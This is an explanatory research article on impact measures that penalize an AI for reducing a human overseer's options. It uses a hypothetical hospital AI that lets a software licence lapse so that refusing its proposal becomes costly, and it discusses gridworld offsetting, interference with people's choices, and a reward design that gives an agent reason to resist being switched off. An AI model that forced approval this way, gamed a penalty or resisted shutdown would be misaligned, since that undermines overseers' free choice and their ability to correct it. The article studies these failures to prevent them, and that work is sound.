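# Impact Measures That Penalize Reducing a Human Overseer's Options

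## How preparation can make refusal costly, and how impact is measured

In AI safety research, an impact measure scores how much an action changes what can still be achieved afterwards. Designers subtract this score from an AI system's reward as a penalty, so that the system does its task without causing unnecessary disruption. Researchers proposed these measures mostly with physical damage in mind, such as broken vases and wrecked equipment. A less obvious harm is possible when an AI needs approval from a human overseer. Before asking, the AI can prepare in ways that leave the overseer free to refuse but give refusal serious consequences. It is an open question whether the proposed measures would penalize such preparation, and whether they would leave useful preparation unpenalized.

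### A hospital and five moves

In this reference's own illustration, an AI system at a hospital prepares a possible move from the old patient-records system to a new one. The administrator is the overseer, and the move can't happen without her approval. The value of refusing is how good the outcome is, by her own judgment, if she says no. With no preparation, refusing is worth 10 to her and approving is worth 7, so she refuses. These numbers and all the arithmetic on them are also this reference's own.

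Before it asks, the AI can make one of five moves:

| Move | What happens | Refusing is worth | Approving is worth | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | The AI simply asks | 10 | 7 | Refuses, gets 10 |
| Draft | The AI builds a test copy of the new system | 10 | 9 | Refuses, gets 10 |
| Freeze | The AI pauses entry into the old system for a test | 9 | 8 | Refuses, gets 9 |
| Lapse | The old licence runs out; reinstating it costs 5 | 5 | 7 | Approves, gets 7 |
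| Delete | The AI erases the old data | impossible | 7 | Approves, gets 7 |
| Bundle | Lapse, plus a much better new system | 5 | 11 | Approves, gets 11 |

After either Draft or Freeze, the administrator still says no, because the new system has become more attractive but not enough to change her decision. She keeps what she had, minus one point for the disruption in the case of Freeze.

After Lapse, the administrator approves the new system. It is still worth 7 to her, but having to reinstate the old one reduces that option's value from 10 to 5. Nobody has lied to her, and approving is now the right choice, so an auditor who read the minutes would find a well-informed administrator picking the better of two options. She still ends up with 7 where she had 10. Any reduction greater than 3 would have led her to approve, because she preferred the old system by 3.

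This kind of preparation is agenda-forcing, meaning that it wins approval by making refusal a worse option rather than improving the proposal. Political scientists know the tactic from votes in which a bad fallback helps the proposer.

The moves affect the decision by removing an option, making it worse, or improving the alternative. Delete removes the option of refusing, so the approval that follows is a formality. Lapse leaves that option formally open but makes refusing worse. Draft only improves the alternative. Real preparation will often combine these effects, so the table includes Freeze and Bundle. Freeze lowers the value of refusing by one point and raises the value of approving by one. In Bundle, the new system is worth 11 and would have beaten the old one even with the licence intact, so the lapse wasn't needed to win her approval. She finishes better off than she started, but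 her fallback is as poor as it is after Lapse.

Any proposed measure should penalize Lapse but not Draft. Meeting only one of these requirements is easy. A penalty on all preparation would cover Lapse, but the AI would then never prepare anything, and Draft would go unpenalized if there were no penalty at all.

### Why a penalty at all

The AI could choose Lapse without any ill will towards the administrator. Suppose its designers reward it when the hospital goes live on the new system, which sounds reasonable. The reward includes no penalty for letting the old licence lapse, and choosing Lapse leads the administrator to approve the new system instead of refusing it.

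*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates the general problem with the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room and has a vase of water in its path. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designers can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but they would also have to anticipate everything else the robot could damage, such as electrical sockets and walls. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so an AI that optimizes it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task.

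*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats reward design as a game played in rounds. The designers supply a reward, the AI optimizes it, and the designers see what went wrong and supply a better one. This works as long as the mistakes are reversible. If a factory robot breaks an expensive machine in the first round, even a perfect reward in the second round will not repair it.

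*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the reward into a part about the task and a part about how to behave in the environment regardless of the task. Designers can usually write the first part, since the task is what they are thinking about. The second is harder to write because it has to cover everything else that could happen. The hospital's licence, for example, matters a great deal, but nobody setting up a migration project would think to list it. Because people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, a penalty on large changes can serve as a rough substitute for this second part.

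Concern about side effects now extends beyond examples of robots and vases. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details on their own "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

### Reward minus penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the basic idea as U = u − μR, where u is the AI's goal, R is the penalty for impact and μ sets how much the penalty matters. They wanted u to have an upper bound that the AI can come close to without much difficulty, and R to have none, so that the AI could never justify an enormous impact by an even more enormous gain. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the form that most later work follows. At each step t the AI receives

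r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and sₜ₊₁ is the resulting state. The formula compares sₜ₊₁ with a baseline state, s′ₜ₊₁. The deviation measure d turns the difference between the two states into a penalty, and β is the penalty's weight. Lindner and colleagues treat the baseline, deviation measure and weight as three separate design choices, and find that most proposals in the literature fit this pattern.

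The weight β has to be high enough to prevent side effects but low enough to allow effects that the task requires. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with two errands. An agent that walks across a room can avoid breaking a vase by taking a few extra seconds to go around it, while an agent that makes an omelette has to break eggs. With a suitable β, the penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the few seconds saved, but the penalty for breaking the eggs does not outweigh the reward for making the omelette. On the podcast AXRP, Krakovna suggested starting with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent does something useful. She called the method ad hoc, and it can fail if the steps are so large that they skip the range of suitable weights.

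Overman and Bayati (2026) also apply this pattern to language-model agents in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They score each candidate action with several auxiliary evaluators, such as smaller models, and penalize the action by how far its scores differ from those of a cautious default, such as deferring or doing nothing. They adjust the penalty's weight during operation, raising it after bad outcomes.

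The symbols come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away has a little over a third of the weight of an immediate one.

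Two further quantities recur in almost every proposal, and Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, define both in the usual way. The value function of a policy assigns to each state s the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows the policy:

V(s) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the same sum when the agent takes action a now and follows the policy from then on. The optimal versions assume the best possible policy. The no-op is the action of doing nothing. In Krakovna and colleagues' definition, it has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Q(s, a) minus Q(s, no-op) is what the agent gains or loses by taking action a now instead of waiting.

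### Compared with what?

The oldest and simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the AI began. In the hospital example, that is the first day of the project, when the old system was running on a valid licence. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that an agent penalized for every departure from the starting state will resist all change, including changes other people make.

Krakovna and colleagues built a grid world to show this. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent must walk to a goal square, and it can get there just as fast whether or not it touches the dish. Once the customer has eaten, the agent can no longer reach any state with the sushi intact, and a penalty on lost states counts this loss against it. So the agent takes the dish off the belt. This is interference, and the penalty caused it in the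 experiment, since an agent with no penalty left the sushi alone most of the time.

The inaction baseline removes the problem by comparing the world with how it would have been if the AI had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent isn't penalized for it. Armstrong and Levinstein took "never acted" to mean that nobody ever switched the AI on. They imagined sending the start signal down a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, and compared the futures in which the signal gets through with those in which it doesn't. Krakovna and colleagues instead use an AI that is present but always chooses the no-op. Lindner and colleagues note that these two baselines can differ, because an AI can influence its surroundings just by being present. For example, an administrator with an idle AI in the building may plan differently from one who never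 bought it.

The inaction baseline also has a fault, as a second conveyor belt example shows. This belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Rescuing the vase makes the world differ from the baseline, in which the vase breaks, and the agent can be penalized for that difference at every step. The agent then does best to collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. This is called offsetting. In the experiments, it occurred with several of the penalties, while an agent with no penalty almost always behaved well.

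Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. It compares the current state with the one that would have followed had the AI skipped only its last action. Once the vase is safely off the belt, later actions are compared with a state in which the vase is safe, and the agent is penalized for each action only once.

Comparing states one step after an action misses delayed effects. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, so the comparison finds no breakage. By the time the vase breaks, it would have broken even without the agent's latest action, so the baseline includes the breakage too. Designers can fix this with inaction rollouts, which simulate what follows if the AI does nothing from now on. They run one rollout from the actual state and one from the baseline state, then compare them. The vase breaks only in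 the first, so the measure penalizes the action that put it on the belt. Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later moment, which misses whatever happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step, giving less weight to distant ones. The same issue arises in the hospital if the AI brings about Lapse by cancelling a renewal today for a licence that expires next month. The licence is valid tomorrow either way, and only a rollout of more than a month includes the expiry.

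The choice among these baselines remains unsettled. Krakovna preferred the stepwise baseline when she ran the experiments, but later told AXRP that she no longer did. Her counterexample is an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Under the stepwise baseline, the open door immediately becomes the default, so the agent has no reason to close it before the wind or a burglar gets in. Closing the door is also offsetting, but in this case it is desirable. She also pointed out that "doing nothing" is clearly defined in a grid world, where the designer supplies a no-op, but much less clearly defined elsewhere.

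### Whose abilities count

The deviation measure determines which changes are penalized, and the main proposals base it on the AI's own options. Relative reachability penalizes the average loss in how easily the AI can reach states of the world. Attainable utility preservation penalizes any change, up or down, in the AI's ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals. Krakovna summed up the whole family on AXRP by saying, "It's all about the agent preserving its future options." Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues criticize this focus and propose rewarding the AI for the welfare and future agency of others instead. Objectives based on human empowerment (how much a person's actions determine future states, measured in bits) also focus on the human.

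Measuring the AI's abilities makes sense in the game that Turner and colleagues describe, because the AI must still be able to pursue the right goal once the designers have found it. Every number in the hospital table, however, measures what the administrator gets. Her options and the AI's overlap because both depend on the same licence and data, but the general formula doesn't link the two.

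## School budget votes: how a bad default wins approval

In the mid-1970s, twenty-two US states required referendums on local school taxes and budgets. Typically, school officials proposed a budget, residents voted yes or no, and the law set a fallback, the amount schools could spend if residents voted no. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modeled such votes and found that a worse fallback leads voters to approve a larger budget. Lapse has a similar effect in the hospital, where the administrator approves a system she would otherwise have turned down. The model also shows how much the proposer gains from a bad fallback, and economists have tested the model on real votes.

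### The setter's advantage

Economists had usually assumed that political competition gives the median voter the budget she wants. Half the electorate wants to spend no more than she does and half wants to spend no less, so a candidate who promises any other amount loses to one who promises hers. Romer and Rosenthal's model replaces this competition with a single agenda setter, who makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. If the majority votes no, a fallback that the setter doesn't control takes effect. The median voter can't reject the proposal and wait for her preferred budget, because nobody will propose it.

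The setter wants the largest budget that will pass. As in the hospital example, the setter need not have bad intentions. Romer and Rosenthal had in mind people such as school superintendents, who may sincerely believe that spending more on their service is good for the community.

A simplified version with one voter shows the mechanism. Suppose her ideal level of spending is v, and she dislikes overspending exactly as much as underspending by the same amount. The fallback q is below v, so a no leaves her v − q short of her ideal. A proposal x above v leaves her x − v over it. She votes yes as long as the proposal is no further from her ideal than the fallback is:

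x − v ≤ v − q, which means x ≤ 2v − q

The setter therefore proposes 2v − q. If v = 10 and the fallback is 8, the voter approves 12. If the fallback is 4, she approves 16. Every unit taken off the fallback adds a unit to the budget. The voter also ends up worse off, 6 units from her ideal instead of 2. With a fallback of 10 or more, the voter would reject any increase, so the setter has no leverage.

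Romer and Rosenthal's own result covers many voters and doesn't need the symmetry. They assume only that each voter's satisfaction rises with spending up to some ideal level and falls beyond it. If the fallback is below the median ideal and the same tax rules apply to the fallback and the proposal, lowering the fallback never reduces the budget that passes.

In one of their examples, which is close to the hospital's situation, a highway department proposes a new bridge that would require demolishing the old one. The better the old bridge, the less voters will agree to spend on its replacement. If the old bridge is bad enough, they approve a budget larger than any of them wants. In standard cost-benefit analysis, however, if a new bridge is worth building at all, its best size doesn't depend on the old one's condition.

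The model also implies, counterintuitively, that voters can be better off if the setter may raise some tax without asking them. If the setter must ask about every dollar, the fallback is zero, and the setter can threaten voters with having no service at all. Romer and Rosenthal raised the same worry about "zero-base" budgeting, a reform then before Congress that would have made federal programs justify their budgets from nothing every five years. They thought an agency might well welcome a low fallback.

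### Oregon's schools

Oregon was a good place to test the model. A school board there could raise a certain amount each year without a vote, but it needed voters' approval for anything above that. The amount was based on the district's spending in 1916, increased by 6 percent a year. It varied widely between districts, and in many of them it was zero. Current officials couldn't change it. If budgets followed the median voter's wishes, this amount should have had no effect on them.

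In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) studied 111 Oregon districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. They modelled each district's proposed spending per student from household income, the local tax cost and the number of students per household, and estimated how much the fallback added to that spending. They also estimated that a fallback below $211 per student was too small to keep the schools open. Proposals were 14.3 percent higher in districts just below this threshold than in districts just above it. The reported standard error implies a range of roughly 4 to 25 percent, so the effect is fairly clear, though its size is uncertain. In some districts a failed vote did close the schools for several months, but this was very rare.

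Voters gained little by holding out. The first proposal failed in 42 of the districts. Officials brought back the same budget in 16 of those districts and a slightly larger budget in three others, and there was a cut of more than 2 percent in only ten. All 42 had passed a budget by the fourth attempt.

These results don't fit the simple formula everywhere. Above the threshold, a higher fallback is associated with somewhat higher proposals, whereas 2v − q implies lower ones. Ladha and colleagues had expected that the effect could go either way when officials were unsure who would vote, and they report that earlier work on Oregon had failed to match the version of the model in which the setter knows everything. Their data support a jump in proposals at the point where a no vote would close the schools much more than they support a steady one-unit fall in proposals for each one-unit rise in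 the fallback.

The voters also seem to have misjudged their fallback. They acted as if their district's state grants did not exist, although the grants averaged $229 per student and the district would have kept them after a no vote. If voters had known about the grants, those in nearly every district would have considered it above the threshold. Part of the officials' leverage therefore came from what voters believed would happen after a no vote. An AI could use the same kind of leverage on an overseer without changing her fallback, by leaving her too pessimistic about it.

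Later studies found the effect mainly in large districts. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 New York districts in 1975–76 and found that large ones behaved more like budget-maximizers, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted. Stevens and Mason returned to Oregon, using referendums from 1981 to 1986, in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (1996). They concluded that officials in large districts used low fallback budgets and the implied threat of closing schools to win more spending than the median voter wanted.

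A change in Oregon's law allowed a more direct test. From 1987 through 1990, a "safety net" set the fallback at no less than the previous year's spending. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) compared votes before and after the change and found that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to use the fallback as a threat. This is better evidence than a comparison between districts, which may differ in ways unrelated to the fallback. Two of the three researchers had proposed the original model, but Stevens and Mason independently reached a compatible conclusion.

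### When the setter can lower the fallback

In all of this work, the setter takes the fallback as given. Now suppose the setter can lower it before making a proposal. With v = 10 and a fallback of 8, the largest budget that can pass is 12. If the setter first lowers the fallback to 4, a budget of 16 can pass. The voter's tastes and the voting rule haven't changed, but she approves a budget she would have rejected under the old fallback. The setter gains by lowering the fallback further as long as each unit of reduction costs the setter less than one unit of budget.

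The AI in the hospital is in this position, and the model allows a more exact definition of agenda-forcing. Call the value of refusing r₀ before the preparation and r₁ after it, and call the value of approving after the preparation a₁. The preparation is agenda-forcing when

r₁ < a₁ < r₀

The first inequality means the overseer now approves. The second means she would have refused if the preparation had not changed the value of refusing. In this reference's own example, Lapse meets both conditions, since 5 < 7 < 10. Draft and Freeze fail the first, because the administrator still refuses. Bundle fails the second, since 11 is more than 10. In the extreme case, Delete, refusing is no longer possible, so r₁ has no value to compare.

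The definition also covers preparation that improves the proposal a little while making refusal much worse. If the AI let the licence lapse and raised the new system from 7 to 9, the administrator would approve, though the improvement alone would not have persuaded her.

An overseer who approves because of agenda-forcing always loses, because she gets a₁ when she could have had r₀. Preparation that leaves the value of refusing at r₀ can't hurt her in this way, provided she judges her options correctly, because she can refuse and keep r₀. So an impact measure has to track the value of refusing, which doesn't change after Draft but falls by 1 after Freeze and by 5 after Lapse.

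It also falls by 5 after Bundle, even though that move leaves the administrator better off. The penalty still makes sense because the AI could win her approval without letting the licence lapse. The lapse only matters if something goes wrong. Suppose the new system turns out to be worth 4. With a valid licence, she could still have the old system, worth 10, but after Bundle the old system is worth only 5. Penalizing the lapse protects her against that loss and still lets the AI offer the better system.

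A low fallback also takes away the AI's reason to make a good proposal. The school officials in the model raise the budget until the voter barely prefers to vote yes. After Lapse, the AI could likewise remove features worth almost 2 points to the administrator from the new system, and she would still approve it.

The effect of a fallback depends on how good it is for the overseer, which may differ from how large it is. Lowering the fallback from 14 to 10 makes refusing better for the voter whose ideal is 10. One of Romer and Rosenthal's results is that if one fallback is at least as good as another for every voter and better for some, the budget that passes under it is never higher than under the other, whichever fallback involves more spending. A measure that penalized every change to the fallback would also penalize improvements.

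### Threats, offers and two baselines

The claim that preparation has lowered the value of refusing requires a baseline to compare that value with. Philosophers have argued about this comparison since Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, most accounts since then explain coercion by how the coerced person's situation changes relative to a baseline.

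The course handout *Coercion* (2026) explains Nozick's account of threats and offers. A proposal is a threat if it would make someone worse off than she would be in the normal and expected course of events, and an offer if it would make her better off. Suppose a man is drowning and a passer-by demands money to save him. If people in that place normally rescue the drowning, the demand is a threat to withhold a rescue he could have expected. If they normally let people drown, it is an offer.

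Nozick saw a difficulty in the case of a slave whose owner beats him every day. The owner says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. Compared with what the slave expects, this is an offer. Compared with what is morally required, it is a threat, because nobody may beat or own him. When the two comparisons give different answers, Nozick uses whichever course of events the recipient prefers as the baseline. The slave prefers the morally required one, so the owner's proposal is a threat. The handout describes this reasoning as unconvincing and suggests calling such proposals immoral offers instead.

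In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer based his account on the moral comparison. He counts a proposal as a threat if refusing it would leave the person with less than she has a right to from the proposer, regardless of what usually happens.

Lapse isn't coercion on Nozick's full definition, which requires one person to threaten another, who knows about the threat. The AI has only arranged for refusal to have bad consequences. Nozick discusses such arrangements separately, and the handout suggests that a complaint of being forced depends on whether the arranger acted in order to block the choice. Similarly, an employer who commits to closing the factory to stop workers from voting for a union is threatening them, while one who would close anyway, and says so only to inform them, is giving a warning. Impact measures compare states of the world and leave out motives, so the baseline is the part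 of this debate that is useful for them.

*Coercive Offers* describes Hillel Steiner's (1975) test for telling offers from threats. The test compares the value of accepting the proposal (a), the value of refusing it (b), and the value of what would have happened if nobody had made it (n). The proposal is an offer if a > b = n, a threat if n > a > b, and a mixture called a "throffer" if a > n > b.

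If n = 10, the value with no preparation, Lapse is a threat (10 > 7 > 5) and Bundle is a throffer (11 > 10 > 5). Freeze fits none of the categories, because refusing (9) is still better than approving (8). *Coercive Offers* criticizes Steiner's test for a similar gap, because a proposal can be an offer even when the person would do better to refuse it.

Read literally, though, the test gives a different answer if the licence lapsed yesterday and the AI asks today. Without the request, the administrator would still have had a lapsed licence, so n = 5 and both Lapse and Bundle become offers. The test identifies a threat only if n refers to a time before the preparation began. The stepwise inaction baseline has a similar weakness because it takes earlier actions as given.

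Entitlement can give another answer again, depending on what the hospital has agreed to:

| Move | Compared with what would have happened | Compared with what she was entitled to |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Refusing loses 1 point | No loss, if the hospital allows short test pauses |
| Lapse, because the AI cancels a renewal | Threat: 7 and 5 are both below 10 | Threat, if she has a right to a valid licence until she decides |
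| Lapse, because the AI never renews | Offer, if the licence would have run out without the AI | Threat, if renewing it was the AI's job |
| Bundle, with a cancelled renewal | Throffer: 11 is above 10 and 5 is below | Offer, if the hospital had agreed to retire the old system once a better one was ready |

The two baselines give the same result for the cancelled renewal but differ most when the AI never renews the licence. If the AI took over renewals from a clerk and nobody else now does them, the licence runs out when the AI does nothing. A comparison with inaction therefore shows no harm, even though the administrator was counting on the AI to renew it.

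Entitlement handles that case better, but it requires first deciding who owes what to whom. *Coercive Wage Offers* objects to moral definitions of coercion for this reason. People who argue over whether capitalist employment is coercive appear to be arguing about freedom. If coercion were a moral concept, they would really be arguing about rights, and once they had settled that, nobody would care whether the word "coercive" applied. For an impact measure the difficulty is practical, because listing all of the administrator's entitlements would be about as hard as listing every side effect.

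Using what is normally expected as the baseline avoids the need for the list, but the AI's repeated behaviour can change what is expected. If the AI lets licences lapse before every request, a lapse becomes normal and the next one no longer counts as a loss. To measure what the administrator has lost, the comparison would have to use her fallback as recorded before the first of these lapses.

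## Relative reachability: options that stay open at a higher price

After Lapse, the administrator can still get the old system back, but she has to pay 5. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018 and revised in 2019, counts whether the AI could still get the old system running and how many steps that would take, but not the price. It therefore penalizes Delete but misses most of what is wrong with Lapse.

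### From one vase to a hundred

The measure starts with the reachability of one state from another. Let N be the number of steps the AI takes to get from state x to state y when it follows policy π. The reachability of y from x is

R(x; y) = max over π of the expected value of γᵣᴺ

The maximum selects the best policy for reaching y, whatever the AI's task is. The reachability discount γᵣ is separate from the γ that discounts rewards. If γᵣ is 0.99, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.99, and a state the AI can never reach has a reachability of 0.

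If designers set γᵣ to 1 instead, the number of steps doesn't matter. Krakovna and colleagues prove that reachability then equals the AI's highest possible probability of ever reaching y. In a world without chance, this probability is either 1 or 0. The undiscounted version therefore penalizes only irreversible changes, while the discounted version also penalizes changes that take time to undo.

Earlier work on safe exploration used reachability more simply, requiring that the AI stay able to return to its starting state. As a penalty, this becomes 1 − R(s; s′), the unreachability of the baseline state s′ from the actual state s. The first irreversible action already raises this penalty to its maximum of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the rest. If the task itself requires an irreversible action, the penalty gives no protection at all. *Avoiding Side Effects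 By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a cooking agent that receives the same penalty for breaking an egg as for setting the kitchen on fire.

Relative reachability replaces the single comparison with an average over all states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max( R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0 )

The sum runs over every state z, and |S| is the number of states. For each z, the formula compares how reachable z is from the baseline and from the actual state. It counts any decrease and ignores any increase.

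Krakovna and colleagues work through a case with two vases and four possible states: both vases intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. With both intact, the agent can reach all four states. After breaking one, it can reach only two, so it has lost half the states and the penalty is 1/2. By the same count, breaking the second vase too would leave one state and raise the penalty to 3/4.

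The count also shows that this sensitivity is limited. With a hundred vases, breaking one already rules out half of all possible arrangements, those in which that vase is intact. Breaking the other ninety-nine can rule out only the remaining half, so by this reference's own arithmetic, the undiscounted penalty for breaking all hundred is less than twice the penalty for breaking one. The measure does penalize greater damage more, which unreachability fails to do, but the penalty is far from proportional to the damage.

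### Three small worlds

To test the measure, Krakovna and colleagues trained simple agents in three gridworlds. They combined each of the three baselines with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility, and varied the discounting and whether the penalty covered only decreases or all differences. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, the last thousand without random exploration, and they averaged results over 20 random seeds. They scaled scores so that 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the bad behaviour that each gridworld was built to expose.

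The scores come from a performance function that represents what the designers really want. The agent never observes it, but the researchers used it to choose the penalty's weight β, taking the best of eight values between 0.1 and 300. A score of 0 is therefore strong evidence against a penalty, since none of the eight weights worked, but a score of 1 is weaker evidence in its favor, because designers elsewhere would have to find the right weight without access to such a function.

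The Box world tests for side effects. A box stands between the agent and its goal, and the shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes the box to the right, and the agent can still push it back. Neither route allows an exact return to the starting state, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The unreachability penalty is therefore 1 for both routes, so the agent takes the shorter one, just as it does with no penalty. Relative reachability penalizes the shorter route more, because putting the box in the corner makes many more states unreachable.

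The other two worlds are the conveyor belts with the sushi and the vase. These are the results for relative reachability when it penalizes only decreases:

| World | No penalty | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0, interference | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Vase, discounted | 0.98 | Good | 0, offsetting | Good |
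| Vase, undiscounted | 0.98 | Good | Good | Good |

The unreachability penalty did not cause interference in the Sushi world, even with the starting-state baseline. The agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always 1 and doesn't affect the agent's choice. The DeepMind blog post *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* describes this as the right behaviour "arguably, for the wrong reason".

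The Sushi world was the closest thing to a definition of interference until Krakovna and colleagues supplied a formal one in the 2020 paper. Their definition considers an agent that receives no task reward, only the extra reward or penalty meant to prevent side effects. This agent has an incentive to interfere if some policy does better than the default policy, such as doing nothing. They prove that their method, which rewards the agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks, creates no such incentive in deterministic worlds if it uses an inaction baseline. In such worlds the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

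Interference matters for an overseer because her own decisions close off options. Suppose the administrator decides to shut down the old system. With a starting-state baseline, the AI loses reward for the states she has ruled out, so it gains by stopping her. In an addition to her AXRP interview, Krakovna similarly warned that an agent with this incentive may try to control its environment to stop people from eliminating options.

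All this evidence comes from very small worlds. Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, object that the method has no guarantees beyond such worlds and requires the agent to observe its environment completely. The exact version of the 2020 paper's method ran out of memory on a puzzle with only three boxes. An agent that used a small neural network to approximate it still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

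### Cancelling the penalty but not the harm

Discounting explains why the agent in the Vase world puts the vase back on the belt. In the inaction baseline the vase has already broken, so states with a broken vase are easy to reach. After rescuing the vase, the agent would need a few steps to break it, so those states are slightly less reachable. This difference produces a small recurring penalty, which the agent avoids by returning the vase. Without discounting, the extra steps don't count, so the rescue incurs no penalty to offset.

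Offsetting is a simple example of a system scoring well on a measure while defeating the measure's purpose, since the penalty falls to zero because the vase is broken.

Something similar can happen in this reference's own hospital illustration. Suppose the AI cancels the renewal, the licence lapses, the administrator signs a binding approval, and the AI then pays 5 of the hospital's money to reinstate the licence. With the discounted measure and the inaction baseline, the penalty ends once the licence is valid again. But the approval still stands, so the hospital has paid to reinstate a system it is about to leave. If the AI had reinstated the licence at its own expense before she decided, it would have restored her fallback. The measure treats the two cases alike because it has no term for when she decides.

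The stepwise baseline removes the motive for reinstating the licence late, but also for reinstating it in time. Lindner and colleagues try to separate good offsetting from bad by what the agent undoes. They think it should undo steps that merely helped it complete the task, such as opening a door on the way to the shop, but not the task's consequences. This doesn't settle the hospital case. The lapse was a step towards approval, so under their rule reinstating the licence would count as good offsetting even after the administrator has signed.

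Krakovna prefers to change the task reward. On AXRP she argued that the Vase world's reward is badly designed because it rewards the agent once for the rescue, when it should reward it for every moment the vase stays whole. She had already had to patch an early version in which the agent collected the reward repeatedly by moving the vase on and off the belt. Lindner and colleagues object that a high reward for the finished state can outweigh side effects that occur in that state, that many tasks have no finished state, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward after its task is done has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that offsetting is still an unsolved problem.

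### What the licence costs

The table applies the measure to the hospital's five moves. The calculations are this report's own. They assume that the baseline is the hospital with a valid licence, that reinstating a lapsed licence takes ten steps, and that resuming entry into the old system after Freeze takes one. The last two columns show the share of reachability lost for a state in which the old system is running.

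| Move | Refusing is worth | Loss, undiscounted | Loss, γᵣ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 10 | 0 | At most 0.01 |
| Freeze | 9 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Lapse | 5 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Lapse, with reinstatement in one step at triple the price | −5 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Delete | Impossible | 1 | 1 |

Bundle has the same losses as Lapse because its better new system only adds options, and the measure doesn't count increases. Draft can lose up to 0.01 because the AI would need a step to remove the test copy.

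Without discounting, the measure penalizes only Delete. The AI can reinstate the licence after Lapse, so every state remains reachable and the loss is zero.

Discounting helps a little. After Lapse, the reachability of the old system falls to 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, so the measure now penalizes Lapse, but only about a tenth as much as Delete, even though Lapse was enough to win the approval.

The triple-price row shows that this small penalty doesn't track how much the administrator loses. If the supplier can reinstate the licence in one step but charges 15, refusing is worth −5 to her, far less than after an ordinary lapse. Yet the loss in reachability drops from 0.10 to 0.01, because the AI needs fewer steps. Lapse now scores the same as Freeze, under which she lost only one point. Raising β can't separate the two, because it multiplies both penalties by the same factor.

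Krakovna and colleagues point out this gap. Their discounted measure accounts for the time needed to reach a state but not for the negative reward incurred on the way. An agent might reach a state in one step and still incur a large negative reward. They suggest adding a term for this but don't work one out.

In a rough version for the hospital, each point the administrator gives up by refusing lowers the old system's reachability by 0.05. The losses then become 0.06 for Freeze, 0.35 for Lapse and 0.76 for the triple-price lapse. These figures are again this reference's own. The order of the losses now matches the fall in the value of refusing, so the repair could work in principle.

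The only reward in the formula is the AI's task reward, which in the hospital is given for going live and doesn't include the licence fee. For the repair to work, designers would have to add the fee and every other bad consequence that an AI could attach to a refusal, a list that an impact penalty was supposed to spare them. They would also need an exchange rate between steps and these consequences, which is simply assumed in the 0.05 above.

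The 2020 paper does not close this gap. In it, a future task gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal state and 0 otherwise, discounted for each step. Krakovna and colleagues expect such simple tasks to cover most of what people care about, since an agent that has kept two vases intact can also do a task that needs both. This reasoning works for vases, but getting the old system back without paying 5 is not a goal state unless the state also includes how much money the hospital has.

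Designers could include the money in the state description. Krakovna told AXRP that this description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing differences that matter to people. Money matters to the administrator, so the hospital's bank balance belongs in the state. After Lapse, the AI can't immediately reach the state in which the old system is running and the 5 is unspent, and the measure counts this as a loss. But the hospital has an income, and the undiscounted measure allows unlimited time, so the AI can wait for the balance to recover and the loss returns to zero. The discounted measure counts the wait, but a rich hospital recovers the same fee so quickly that there is almost no penalty.

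### Weighting the states

The other fix that Krakovna and colleagues suggest is to give each state its own weight in the average, perhaps learned from human feedback. A detailed model of a hospital has an enormous number of states, and in a plain average the loss of patient records may count no more than the loss of some arrangement of office chairs. Weights would let designers make the old system matter more.

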